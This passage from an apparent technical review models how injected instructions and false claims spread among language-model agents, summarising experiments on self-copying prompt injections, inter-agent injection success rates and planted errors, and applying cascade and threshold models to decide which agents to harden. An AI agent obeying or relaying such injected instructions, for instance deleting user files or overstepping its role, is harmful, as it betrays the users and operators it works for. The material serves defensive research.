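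Each of the six agents first received the request from one sender, so one source was enough for the request to succeed. If the request had a 50% chance of succeeding at each agent, it would have succeeded at all six less than 2% of the time. But the researchers selected this single demonstration as a case study, so it is not enough to estimate the success rate reliably.

Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. The instruction reached every agent after 4.7 turns in the town of 10 and about 10.7 turns in the town of 50. If each agent talks to one other per turn, the number of compromised agents can at most double each turn, so the minimums are four and six turns. The spread was therefore fairly close to the fastest possible, at least in the small town. The instruction could not have spread from a single agent if each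 of the others had needed to receive it from two different sources.

In the towns, how long the instruction lasted also depended on memory. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by a score for importance. The instruction lasted because it also induced the model to give it the highest score. Without that addition, it disappeared after about three turns. A cascade model in which agents never revert would describe the version with the addition well but badly overstate the effect of the version without it.

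*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured the chance of transmission more directly. The researchers let a compromised agent talk to a fresh one, wiped the conversation so that the instruction could survive only in the agents' files, and then introduced the newly compromised agent to another fresh one. They had used an automated search to tune the instruction's wording to spread, and the tasks it gave agents ranged from writing an advertisement to deleting a user's files.

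The first agent converted its partner in 61% of conversations. After that, the rate depended on where an agent had stored the instruction. Agents that had put it in the file loaded at the start of every session converted 55% of their partners, and those that had put it elsewhere converted 17%. Since 88% had put it in that file, the average was about 50%, and it stayed roughly steady as the chain grew. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, an instruction with a chance p of spreading per encounter tends to keep spreading if each compromised agent meets more than 1/p others, which is about two here.

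Each encounter in this experiment was a whole conversation, so the 50% is a rate per conversation, not per message. The failures also had different causes. An agent that had stored the instruction outside its start-up file usually failed to pass it on because it never raised the subject, so its partner seldom had anything to refuse. Such an agent would probably fail with all its receivers in the same session, whereas the independent cascade model assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

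In a second experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues put one compromised agent in a team of six coding agents. Adoption was much lower when that agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to convert the rest. When it could reach the whole team, it did much of the spreading itself and could keep sending messages, which the researchers think reinforced the effect. But repeated messages from one sender still count as a simple contagion in Centola and Macy's sense, because no second source is necessary.

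Susceptibility varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to these instructions, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In a deployment that mixes models, some agents may therefore already be resistant, and the operator should find out which before choosing the agents to harden. Most of the experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, chosen partly because they were easier to convert, so the rates are not typical of all models.

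Paul and Nandy (2026) reported a lower figure in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, where they attacked a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. Injections through messages between agents succeeded in 31% of attempts, although the agents were told to reject unauthorised requests. The 31% is a high estimate for that team, because they reported the result for the most vulnerable of three models and reworded attacks that failed. They counted an attack as successful when the receiving agent overstepped its role, whether or not it passed the instruction on.

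### Errors that spread without an order to copy them

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one plausible but outdated notice in a single agent and counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. They tested six common frameworks with teams of three or four agents. In five frameworks every agent adopted the error, and in the sixth an average of 89% did. The error spread even in the teams that had an agent to review the others' work.

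To describe the spread, Xie and colleagues used a version of the independent cascade. If s_j is the probability that sender j has adopted the error, an agent that has not yet adopted it does so in the next round with probability

1 − Π (1 − β s_j), where the product runs over the agent's senders.

In this model, β is the chance that one sender succeeds in one round. Each sender gets a new chance every round, instead of the single chance it gets in the standard model. A second parameter allows agents to drop the error later.

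Xie and colleagues fitted the formula to runs in which five agents passed on a meaningless code word for five rounds, with twenty runs for each network shape. The formula followed the observed curves closely. The fitted chance of an agent dropping the word was at most 2.5% per round, so the rule that agents never revert suits short tasks like these. They did not fit a threshold model for comparison, but each run began with only one agent having the word, so a rule that required two senders could not have produced the spread.

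The independent cascade model matches the fitted values of β less well. If β described only how easily one agent converts another, it should be the same in every network. It was 0.92 in a chain (where each agent has one sender), 0.67 in a star, and 0.37 when each of the five agents heard from all the others. Fits to logs of real attacks gave 0.59 and 0.99 for chains and between 0.22 and 0.47 for the other shapes. A message seems to have less effect when it arrives among several others, which the weights in the linear threshold model represent. The fits are rough because they assume that all agents are equally likely to have adopted after the first round. But Papadopoulos and colleagues saw something similar when they moved their experiment to a simulated social network, where unrelated posts diluted the instruction and it stopped spreading.

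So a combination of the two models may best describe how an injected instruction spreads. One sender can be enough, but that sender's chance of success falls as the receiver gets more messages from elsewhere.

### Central agents and network shape

Where an error enters can matter more than how persuasive it is. In two frameworks where a supervisor coordinates the workers, Xie and colleagues found infection rates of 100% when they planted the error in the supervisor, but only 10% and 16% when they planted it in a worker. If these rates are shares of the team, the compromised worker itself often failed to repeat the error, since one worker would already be 25% of a team of four. The supervisor is the only route between workers, so it is the obvious agent to harden.

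Xie and colleagues also propose a formula for predicting whether an error will grow. They multiply β by the largest eigenvalue of the network's matrix of channels, which reflects how strongly influence feeds back through loops, and compare the result with the rate at which agents drop the error. The same theory ranks entry points by eigenvector centrality, which scores an agent highly if it is connected to other high-scoring agents.

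The formula doesn't work for deployments that only pass work forward. A network without loops has a largest eigenvalue of 0, so the formula predicts no growth, yet the error reached 92% of the agents in the chain. It would also wrongly predict no growth for the software team. Xie and colleagues describe the formula as a heuristic, and an operator should at least restrict it to networks where agents talk back and forth.

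Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NetSafe*, compared five network shapes. Each had five honest agents and one attacker, which argued for false answers throughout ten rounds of discussion. When the task was to judge simple facts, the honest agents' accuracy fell as follows:

| Network | First round | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93% | 84% |
| Everyone connected | 94% | 80% |
| Cycle | 94% | 78% |
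| Binary tree | 94% | 75% |
| Star | 95% | 67% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that better-connected networks are more vulnerable. Their results only partly support this, because the network with the most channels did better than three of the others. Its agents heard from the attacker every round, but also from four honest agents.

The attacker's eigenvector centrality predicted the damage better. Across the five network shapes, final accuracy tended to be lower when the attacker was more central, with a rank correlation of −0.90 for both simple facts and common-sense questions, but almost no relationship for mathematical problems. Five networks is a small sample, but the result gives some support to using centrality to identify where a false claim does the most harm.

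The decline took many rounds, so repetition mattered here. Yu and colleagues' figures for mathematical problems also hint that agents reinforced each other. In the fully connected network, one attacker reduced accuracy by about 4% compared with no attackers, and five reduced it by about 50%. If each of the five independently had a 4% chance of turning a correct answer wrong, the reduction would be only 18%. Misled agents repeating the wrong answers may explain part of the difference.

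Some content barely spread. Biased statements left the honest agents' accuracy at 99.8% or higher. When five attackers produced harmful text and only one honest agent remained, a toxicity filter scored the attackers' output at 0.92 and the honest agent's at 0.10. If the incoming weights add up to 1, the linear threshold model predicts that an agent is certain to adopt a behaviour once all its senders have. The weights would have to add up to much less than 1 for the model to describe this honest agent.

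### One, two and three exposures

Paul and Nandy measured a rate close to 30%. Suppose an agent has three senders, and each adopting sender has an independent 30% chance of converting the agent. The table compares this case with two threshold rules.

| Senders that have adopted | Independent, 30% each | Equal weights, random threshold | Two senders required |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 33% | 0% |
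| Two | 51% | 67% | 100% |
| Three | 66% | 100% | 100% |

The first column has no threshold, and no number of senders makes adoption certain.

The first two rules are almost impossible to tell apart in a test with one adopting sender. Using three makes them easy to distinguish, because a single refusal then rules out the second rule, and ten trials would almost always include a refusal if the first rule is correct.

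Repeated messages from the same sender also raise the probability if each one has an independent chance of converting the receiver. At 30% per message, ten messages convert the receiver 97% of the time. A channel that looks fairly safe for one message can therefore become almost certain to transmit the injected instruction over a long task.

Repeated messages may not give independent chances of converting an agent, though. Perhaps 30% of agents always obey a certain instruction and the other 70% never do, in which case ten messages would convert no more agents than one. The large differences between models make this at least partly plausible. An operator could check by sending the same agents the instruction several times in a controlled test and seeing whether those that refused at first obey later.

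### Two paths to the same agent

Under the independent cascade model, the expected spread is still submodular in the set of seeds, so an attacker who chooses injection points greedily is still guaranteed at least 63% of the maximum expected spread.

Several live paths can lead to the same agent, and hardening protects that agent only if every one of those paths contains a hardened agent.

An example with four agents shows the difference. A compromised source sends an injected instruction to two relays, A and B, and both relays send it to a target. Every message succeeds, so without hardening the relays and the target all adopt the instruction. Hardening A saves only A, because the target still receives the instruction through B. Hardening B as well saves both B and the target, so returns increase from one agent saved to two.

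If the target instead had a random threshold and gave each relay half its weight, hardening A would save 1.5 agents on average and hardening B would save another 1.5.

The size of the problem depends on how reliably the instruction spreads. Suppose the source always converts the relays, but each relay converts the target with probability p. Hardening the first relay saves 1 + p − p² agents and hardening the second saves 1 + p, a difference of p². When p is 30%, the savings are nearly equal, at 1.21 and 1.30. When p is 97%, they are 1.03 and 1.97. Exchanging more messages raises p, so it makes greedy selection more likely to go wrong.

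When transmission is certain, it can fail as badly as it did with fixed thresholds. If a thousand targets sit behind the same two relays, hardening both relays saves all 1,002 agents, but hardening any one agent saves only that agent.

Rankings handle parallel relays poorly too. VoteRank lowers the second relay's score after electing the first, because the two get votes from the same neighbours. Betweenness divides credit among equally short routes, so each relay scores lower when there are more relays in parallel, even though the operator then has to harden more agents to block every route.

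Hardening has diminishing returns again when there is only one path to each agent, as in the trees of parents and subagents that Cai and colleagues describe. Each subagent inherits from one parent, so hardening an agent protects its descendants from anything passed down from above it. Greedy selection has its guarantee again if inheritance is the only route, but not if subagents can also message each other.

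### Cutting every path

When transmission is close to certain, removing routes to a dangerous agent does little until the last one is gone. In the software team, the Deployer is the agent that can release harmful work. If the attack enters at the Browser and thresholds are random, hardening the Planner lowers the Deployer's chance of adopting the instruction from 58% to 17%. But if every message succeeds, the Deployer adopts it anyway, because the instruction still travels through the Retriever and the Writer.

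The operator therefore needs a set of agents that includes at least one from every path between the entry points and the dangerous agents. Menger's theorem, a standard result in graph theory, gives the size of the smallest such set. If there is one dangerous agent and no entry point sends directly to it, that size equals the largest number of paths from the entry points to the dangerous agent that share no other agent. Network-flow algorithms find the smallest set quickly even in large networks, and they can allow for agents that cost different amounts to harden.

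Suppose the Deployer cannot be hardened and an attack may enter at the Browser or Intake. One path to the Deployer runs from the Browser through the Retriever and the Writer, and another runs from Intake through the Planner and the Coder. The paths share only the Deployer, so the operator needs to harden at least two other agents to protect it. Hardening the Planner and either the Writer or the Retriever is enough. The Retriever is the better choice because hardening it also keeps the Writer safe. If both entry points are equally likely, hardening the Planner and the Retriever saves 5.5 agents on average, compared with 5 for the Planner and the Writer.

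Greedy selection would find the better pair here, but hardening one agent can still increase the benefit of hardening another. When the attack enters at the Browser, hardening the Writer saves one agent if no other agent is hardened and two if the Planner is already hardened.

The problem is much harder when the budget is smaller than the cut. Each group of targets with two relays is lost unless both relays are hardened, so choosing relays to save as many agents as possible is the same NP-hard problem of points and lines that arose with fixed thresholds. It can therefore be easier to protect one critical agent completely than to choose the best partial protection for the whole deployment.

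A cut also depends on an accurate deployment graph. If the operator overlooks a channel through shared memory, the instruction can bypass every hardened agent. Under random thresholds, a missing channel would usually weaken the protection only somewhat. Before relying on a cut, the operator should trace harmless marked text through the running system and check that it never bypasses the hardened agents.

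### Choosing a model for each behaviour

For self-copying instructions, the independent cascade model is the better starting point. The operator should estimate the chance of transmission over a whole task, because a channel may carry many messages. If that chance is high, the operator should cut the paths to the agents that could do serious harm. If it is low, greedy selection on simulated cascades is sensible, though it has no general guarantee.

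It is less clear which model fits false claims. One sender can start a cascade of errors, as in Xie and colleagues' experiments, but honest messages dilute the claim, and several attackers together may have more effect than their separate chances of success would suggest. An operator could run both models with the measured rates and prefer to harden agents that are good choices in each. For norms and beliefs that need support from several sources, a threshold model is the natural choice if agents have measurable thresholds.

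A single attack can also combine the two kinds of spread. On Microsoft Research's platform, the attacker manipulated one agent into posting a false accusation against another and nudged a few more to endorse it. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting details. The researchers don't report comparing this with a single unsupported post, so how much the endorsements mattered is uncertain. If they did matter, a self-copying instruction could supply them by first converting several agents, each with a single message. Those agents would then be the separate sources that a threshold requires, so hardening agents against the instruction would also help contain belief in the accusation.

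## Measured adoption thresholds of language-model agents

The linear threshold model assumes that an agent responds to the weighted share of its senders that have adopted. Researchers have tested this on language-model agents by varying how many contacts have adopted a belief or behaviour and recording how often the agent adopts it too. Adoption often rises steeply at some point, as a threshold model requires. But that point depends on the number of contacts, who they are, what they are spreading and which model the agent runs on, so no single threshold describes an agent.

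### Measuring a response curve

The response curve f(m,k) is the probability that an agent adopts a behaviour when m of its k contacts have adopted it. To estimate one point on the curve, a researcher tells the agent in a prompt that m of its k contacts have adopted the behaviour, asks for a one-word decision, and repeats the query many times. The share of positive answers is the estimate. Doing this for other values of m and k gives the rest of the curve.

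Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured curves in this way for Mistral-7B, a small open model. In each prompt, they described a social-media user who tries to maximise engagement, quoted a post, told the model that m of the k peers the user follows support it, and asked whether the user will reshare it. They made 200 queries for each combination of m and k, which keeps the standard error below 4 percentage points, and covered 147 values of k between 1 and 155.

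Adoption thresholds are much harder to measure in people than in language-model agents, because people remember earlier questions, get tired, and may behave differently in a laboratory than elsewhere. An agent without memory will answer the same question 200 times as if it were new, and a researcher can change one detail of the prompt and keep everything else fixed. As Baumann and Starnini point out, an agent that gets the same prompt in a test and in a population also behaves the same in both. This advantage applies only if the deployed agent's prompt matches the one in the test.

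### The same share of contacts, different responses

When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the agent did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. The linear threshold model with equal weights treats the two cases as identical, because in both, a fifth of the incoming weight comes from adopters.

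A threshold set as a fixed number of adopters doesn't fit either, because agents with more contacts needed more adopters, though a smaller percentage of their contacts, before they became more likely than not to share. Agents with 20 contacts reached that point when 28% to 34% of those contacts had shared, which is six or seven contacts. Agents with 152 contacts reached it at 8% to 12%, or roughly 12 to 18 contacts.

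The four posts concerned contested political topics, and they differed most when the agent had few contacts:

| Post | Shares when 1 of 2 contacts has | Shares when 1 of 3 contacts has | Share of 20 contacts needed for a 50% chance | Spread in the software team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be stopped." | 4% | 2% | 34% | 2.24 |
| "Migration must be limited." | 41% | 20% | 29% | 4.34 |
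| "The police should be defunded." | 69% | 23% | 32% | 5.71 |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 100% | 82% | 28% | 7.00 |

The last column applies these numbers to the software team, with the Browser as the entry point. It assumes that every agent responds to an unsafe norm as the Mistral agents responded to the post, and that an agent always adopts the norm once all its senders have. The second assumption is close to what Baumann and Starnini measured. With random thresholds, the spread was 4.83 agents. In this column it ranges from just over two agents to seven, although the graph and the model are the same in every row.

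The best agent to harden also depends on the post. Suppose the Browser and Intake are equally likely entry points. For the gun-rights post, hardening the Planner saves 4.09 agents on average and hardening the Retriever saves 3. For "Migration must be stopped", hardening the Retriever saves 0.62 and hardening the Planner saves at most 0.18. With the migration post, an agent with two senders hardly ever adopts after only one of them has, so the norm seldom spreads beyond the Retriever, and most of the benefit of hardening the Retriever comes from keeping the Retriever itself from adopting.

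### Repeated exposure and hidden thresholds

In Baumann and Starnini's simulations, an agent that declines to share gets another chance each time one more of its contacts shares. f(m,k) is the probability of sharing at a single decision. The probability that the agent has shared by the time m contacts have is higher, because it includes all the earlier decisions:

F(m,k) = 1 − (1 − f(1,k)) × (1 − f(2,k)) × … × (1 − f(m,k)).

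Suppose an agent has three contacts and, if it has not already shared, shares with probability 10% after the first contact shares, 30% after the second and 80% after the third. The chance that it has shared by each stage is then 10%, 37% and 87%.

We can also read these figures as a hidden threshold that the agent draws once, before the cascade begins. The threshold is one contact with probability 10%, two with probability 27% and three with probability 50%, and in the remaining 13% of cases the agent never shares. This gives the same cascade as before. For example, an agent that has not shared after one contact has a 27/90 = 30% chance of having a threshold of two, which equals its chance of sharing at the second decision.

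Kempe and colleagues used random thresholds to represent ignorance, but these thresholds can also represent measured behaviour if a measured distribution replaces the uniform one. The order in which contacts share does not affect the final result. F never falls as more contacts share, although f sometimes fell for agents with many contacts.

The equivalence requires independent decisions, so the formula would not hold if remembering a refusal changed an agent's later decisions. The agent might refuse again to stay consistent, or it might give in because it keeps being asked.

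Baumann and Starnini compared predictions from the measured curves with full simulations, in which each of 1,000 agents queried the language model at every decision. They used two random networks, one sparse and one denser, and a third in which a few agents had very many contacts. The predictions were close on all three, including the size of the seed set at which a cascade suddenly took over the network. The post about the police spread slightly earlier than predicted, as did "Migration must be limited", by a smaller margin.

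This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the simulated agents could respond only to the post, m and k. But it does confirm that threshold mathematics works with a smooth, measured probability, even if the population has no thresholds in the ordinary sense.

### Whether returns diminish

Greedy seed selection keeps its 63% guarantee if each additional adopting sender raises an agent's probability of adoption by no more than the previous one did. Because agents get repeated chances to adopt, F is the curve to test for this condition.

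For an agent with two contacts and the post "Migration must be limited", the first adopter raises the probability of sharing to 41% and the second raises it to nearly 100%, adding about 59 points. Returns increase, so the post fails the test. The post about the police passes, because the first adopter adds 69 points and the second about 31. With three contacts it fails too, because the first adopter adds 23 points and the other two must add about 77 between them. With ten contacts, all four posts fail. Agents almost never share when two of ten contacts have shared but almost always do when all ten have, so some later adopter must add far more than the second did.

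An S-shaped curve is nearly flat at first, then gets steeper, and flattens again near the top, so greedy seed selection loses its guarantee.

Hardening senders moves an agent back down the same curve. Suppose an agent has two senders and both have adopted. For the police post, hardening one sender lowers the agent's chance of adopting from about 100% to 69%, and hardening the other removes the remaining 69 points. The second hardening does more than the first, so the defender's returns increase even though the attacker's diminish. For "Migration must be stopped", the defender's returns diminish and the attacker's increase, because hardening one sender lowers the chance from about 100% to 4% and hardening the other removes only the remaining 4 points.

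When an agent has many senders, both the attacker and the operator must change several of them to have much effect. An agent with 20 senders is more likely than not to adopt once six or seven have. If all 20 have adopted, the operator therefore sees a large benefit only after hardening most of them. The linear threshold model with random thresholds is unusual because its straight-line adoption curve gives both sides diminishing returns.

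### The cost of ignoring the number of contacts

Using one measured curve for every agent predicts cascades poorly. To measure the error, Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured curves over all the numbers of contacts that occurred in a network, treated the result as a function of the share of adopting contacts, and predicted the cascades again.

In the network with a few very well-connected agents, the averaged curve predicted that seeding at most 1% of agents would be enough to reach half of them. With the full set of curves, the figure was between 4% and 13%. The average was misleading because it gave each number of contacts equal weight, regardless of how many agents had that number. Only 11% of agents had ten or more contacts, but the curves for these agents, who respond to a small share of their contacts, made up 94% of the average. Weighting the curves by the number of agents each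 applied to reduced the typical error but did not remove it.

Here the averaged curve overstated the danger, but it can also understate it. It did not predict the cascade in the sparse network, where the gun-rights post reached 73% of the agents from a seed set of about 1.6%. The post spread that far because many agents had only two or three contacts, and one was usually enough to convince them.

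A response curve measured in a single large group usually gave worse predictions. Baumann and Starnini applied the curve of an agent with 155 contacts to every agent. When they based it on the share of contacts who had adopted, it predicted that the smallest seed set they considered, 0.5% of agents, would take over every network, but when they based it on the number of those contacts, it predicted almost no spread.

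The error is zero if all agents have the same number of contacts and grows as the numbers become more unequal, which matters for teams where a supervisor may hear from every worker but each worker hears only from the supervisor. A standard correction would not help, because errors on the same network differed by a factor of about two between posts whose curves depended almost equally on the number of contacts.

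### Who endorses a claim and who hears it

Agents also respond to who their contacts are. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) gave agents a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston and told them how many of their ten peers had accepted it. They ran most tests on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and repeated them on Mistral-7B. They read the probabilities of the two possible answers, "adopt" and "decline", directly from the model, so they did not need to query it repeatedly.

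The probability of adoption followed an S-shaped curve as the number of endorsing peers increased, and Banerjee and Moghaddas took the threshold to be the number at which it crosses 50%. For Mistral-7B, the threshold was 2.1 peers for a plausible temperature, 5.2 for a borderline one and 9.9 for an implausible one. The peers' reliability mattered about as much as plausibility. For the Qwen model, the threshold for a plausible forecast was 3 peers if they were experts and 9.4 if they were unreliable.

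The linear threshold model can represent the difference between experts and unreliable peers with unequal weights, so that one expert counts for about three unreliable peers. The threshold itself changes with the plausibility of the claim, so weights cannot represent that effect.

The agent's own instructions had the largest effect. Agents with a "credulous" persona adopted both plausible and implausible claims after one endorsement. Agents with a "hardened" or "sceptical" persona never adopted any claim, even when all ten peers had accepted it. In this narrow test, changing the prompt was therefore enough to harden an agent completely. But the hardening was crude, because these agents also rejected plausible forecasts that all their peers accepted. They would be of little use in a team whose members rely on each other's reports.

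Background information also changed the thresholds. Agents adopted a forecast of 22°C after few endorsements under normal conditions but needed many more when the prompt mentioned a heat wave or a cold snap. An attacker who can edit an agent's context might add background that makes an unsafe claim look ordinary before any peer endorses it.

The effects of claim, source and persona on thresholds were nearly additive. Banerjee and Moghaddas measured 27 combinations on the Qwen model, and a sum of separate effects accounted for 92% of the variation in thresholds. On Mistral-7B the figure was 80%, partly because the model almost always rejected claims from an unreliable source, whatever the claim. An operator might therefore estimate most thresholds without measuring every combination, but would have to check the extreme cases separately.

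The S-shape is less convincing because the experiment's standard persona came close to instructing the agent to have a threshold. It described the agent as tending to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do.

### Differences between language models

Other experiments found S-shaped curves without such an instruction. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), an agent reads a list of everyone else's opinions and chooses between two options with meaningless names. For nine of ten models, the probability of choosing an option closely followed

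P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where m is the share of the others who support the option minus the share who oppose it. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. At β = 0 it chooses at random.

The curve always crosses 50% when the others are evenly split, so only its steepness varies. If 20% of the others support an option, m is −0.6, and an agent with β = 3 chooses that option about 3% of the time, compared with about 23% for an agent with β = 1. For most models, β fell once groups became large enough, so a small minority had more influence on agents in a larger group. This fits Baumann and Starnini's finding that agents with more contacts respond to a smaller share of them.

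More capable models had a stronger majority force. Groups of agents running on Llama 3 70B stopped reliably reaching agreement at about 30 members, those on GPT-4o at about 80, and those on GPT-4 Turbo at about 1,000. These models are now old, but the trend gives no reason to expect that better models will be less inclined to follow each other.

The names of the options also affected agents' choices. Agents strongly preferred "yes" to "no", for example. De Marzo and colleagues avoided this bias by naming the options with random letters and swapping them between rounds. Real norms keep their names, so a shortcut called "approve without review" might spread differently from the same shortcut under another name.

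Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, also found S-shaped responses, but the models they tested had very different thresholds. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed with it, while a dissenting minority was enough for GPT-4o-mini. Moving an agent from yes to no took a different amount of pressure than moving it from no to yes, so the threshold for adopting a behaviour may be a poor predictor of the threshold for dropping it.

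Language models can also have lower thresholds than people. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, repeated two experiments in which people had chosen between energy policies or messaging apps. Five language models made the same kinds of choice, each time in the role of one of the original participants. The researchers did not vary the number of adopters and watch for a jump. They estimated from many choices how much each participant or agent valued the features of each option, and calculated the threshold as

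τ = (U₀ − U) / γ.

Here U₀ is the value of keeping the status quo, U is the value of the new option apart from its popularity, and γ is the weight given to the share of contacts who have adopted it. If U₀ is 2, U is 1.4 and γ is 2, the threshold is 0.3, so the agent adopts once 30% of its contacts have. An operator can harden an agent either by raising U₀, the value it places on its existing procedure, or by lowering γ, the weight it gives to its contacts' choices.

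All five models had lower average thresholds than people in both experiments, and this held for several versions of the prompt. Feng and colleagues also simulated cascades on friendship networks from American schools. Replacing 20% of the people with GPT-3.5 agents multiplied the number of adopters by 2.22 for messaging apps but by only 1.14 for energy policies.

These results also complicate the conclusion about diminishing returns, because people's thresholds clustered near both extremes, while the models' were mostly close to 0. If thresholds become steadily rarer as they increase, and the planner doesn't know which agent has which threshold, the attacker's returns do diminish and greedy seeding keeps its guarantee. The S-shape is common in these measurements, but an operator should not assume it for every behaviour.

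### Clusters, reversals and lasting consensus

An S-shaped response should make a belief spread further in clustered networks, where agents share many contacts, because those contacts can reinforce each other. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested this on networks of 30 agents, using claims that might or might not set off a cascade. On clustered networks, 67% of agents ended up with the belief, compared with 43% on random networks with the same average number of contacts. The difference was smaller but still clear with Mistral-7B (83% compared with 65%) and for claims about commuting times (62% compared with 48%).

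The simulation converted each agent's share of believing neighbours into a number out of ten, so an agent with two believers among four neighbours responded as if it had five among ten. Baumann and Starnini's measurements show that real agents respond differently to these two situations. The comparison between networks of equal density is probably still sound, but the cascade sizes are less reliable.

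In the linear threshold model, agents never revert. To test whether language-model agents do, Banerjee and Moghaddas measured a second curve. They told an agent that it already held the belief and asked whether it would maintain or abandon it, given how many peers agreed. They then simulated a population with some permanent believers, raised their number until the rest of the population adopted the belief, and lowered it again.

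The consensus survived after the permanent believers had gone. For an operator, this would mean that removing the compromised agents does not undo their effect, because the remaining agents keep each other convinced. The gap between the pressure needed to establish a belief and the pressure needed to maintain it was widest for implausible claims.

Agents in *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) behaved less steadily. The researchers ran about 10,000 communities, typically with 32 agents exchanging written messages about mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. In most settings, the largest group of agents never changed sides, but the second-largest group was those that changed sides more than twice. In 11% to 12% of the communities running on GPT-4o-mini and on one of the Qwen models, a clear initial majority later dissolved or became a minority.

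The two experiments' results may differ because Banerjee and Moghaddas told each agent what it already believed. Agents in the other experiment formed their opinions again each round from their persona, the question and the latest messages. If this explanation is right, an unsafe belief will last longer in a deployment where agents keep notes of their own conclusions.

The communities were predictable despite frequent reversals. El and colleagues fitted a model in which each agent has its own leaning and is influenced by its contacts, and it predicted opinions on questions and types of network it had not been fitted to. On mathematics problems, agents with the right answer influenced others more than those with the wrong one. A false claim may therefore need more support than a true one, so counting adopters alone leaves out useful information.

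### Committed minorities

Experiments on conventions study adoption across a whole population. In the naming game, two agents meet, each picks a name from a list, and both gain points if the names match. Agents remember only their last few meetings and are not told that they belong to a larger group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* that groups of 24 agents still settled on a shared name.

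They then added a committed minority of agents that always use a different name, whatever the others do. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that makes everyone else switch. It is a property of the population, whereas an adoption threshold is a property of one agent. Depending on the model and the name, the critical mass ranged from 2% to 67%. With Llama 3.1 70B, one convention collapsed without any committed agents, because the population drifted to the name it preferred.

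Tests of single agents can miss a preference that appears when agents interact. Agents with no memory chose each of two names about equally often, but most populations ended up with the same one. The bias appeared once agents had a history of successes and failures. By the third meeting, Llama 3.1 agents chose the eventual winner about 56% of the time. To predict the outcome, a researcher has to measure both the agent's first choice and its response to each possible history.

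*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds to critics who objected that such results could come from published descriptions of these games in the models' training data. The dispute matters for claims about how conventions arise, but it matters less to an operator, since a convention that agents reproduce from training data can be just as harmful.

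Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, examined whether the position of the committed agents matters. They needed populations of 10,000, too many for live queries, so they reused tables of measured responses to every possible memory of five meetings from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026). The tables covered four models and eleven word pairs.

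These are the median critical masses on two kinds of network:

| Position of the committed agents | A few agents have very many contacts | Contacts more evenly distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

The order was the same for every model and pair of words, apart from ties. This is good evidence that plain degree identifies dangerous positions for this kind of spread, even though the models differ greatly in how easily they change. Degree matters partly because an agent with ten times as many contacts takes part in ten times as many meetings. The result should carry over best to deployments where agents with more channels also send more messages. Passaro and colleagues did not test what happens when an operator hardens the best-connected agents.

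Individual cases varied widely around the medians. In some, the committed agents had to make up at least 95% of the population. In others, between 1 and 32 agents out of 10,000 were enough, and a few conventions again collapsed on their own. For three of the four models, conventions were generally easier to overturn on a network than in a population where everyone could meet everyone, but Llama 3.1's preferred conventions were harder to overturn on a network. A safety test in which all agents talk to each other can therefore overstate how robust a deployment is.

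### From test prompts to real deployments

A language-model agent's adoption threshold depends on the number of senders, the message, its source, the agent's instructions and the direction of change, so a single fixed threshold per agent is a poor description. Feng and colleagues note that the threshold may also shift with each new version of a model. Measuring a response and simulating the cascade from it still worked for shared posts, opinions and conventions, provided the measurement included whatever the agents were responding to.

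Real agents respond to much more than these experiments allowed, including full arguments, who sent them and earlier exchanges. Baumann and Starnini used one small model, one short prompt and four posts, and did not check whether the unusual response to the gun-rights post would persist with different wording. Banerjee and Moghaddas used two small models and harmless claims. Many of the other models tested are also well behind current ones.

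The larger gap is that none of these experiments tested whether an agent would skip a security check or release unreviewed code because other agents had. Safety training might make an agent refuse however many others do it, in which case the curve would stay near 0. Or it might have little effect on a bad habit that looks like ordinary practice. The experiments cannot show which is true because they used weather forecasts and arbitrary names.

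A small deployment may need only a few thousand queries to measure the relevant behaviour. Baumann and Starnini made about two million queries per post because the number of combinations grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. In the software team, the six agents with senders have only 11 combinations of agent and number of adopting senders, so 200 queries for each would total 2,200. If it matters which senders have adopted, there are 18 combinations, which would take 3,600 queries. Each unsafe behaviour needs its own set of queries, as does each change to an agent's model or instructions.

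## Planning when thresholds are unknown, shared or changing

Thresholds vary so much with the message, the sender and the agent's instructions that an operator may not know how the agents will respond. Even good measurements can mislead, because agents on the same model may all turn unsafe together, and an attacker can switch to a message that nobody tested.

### Choosing for several possibilities at once

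An operator who is unsure how the agents will respond can list the possibilities and look for a choice that does reasonably well in all of them. He and Kempe (2016), in *Robust Influence Maximization*, studied this for seeding. Their planner has a set Σ of possible spread functions and knows only that one of them is correct. A seed set S gets the score

ρ(S) = min σ(S) / σ(S*_σ), where the minimum runs over the functions σ in Σ,

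and S*_σ is the best seed set of the same size if σ is correct. A score of 0.8 means that S achieves at least 80% of the best possible spread, whichever function is correct.

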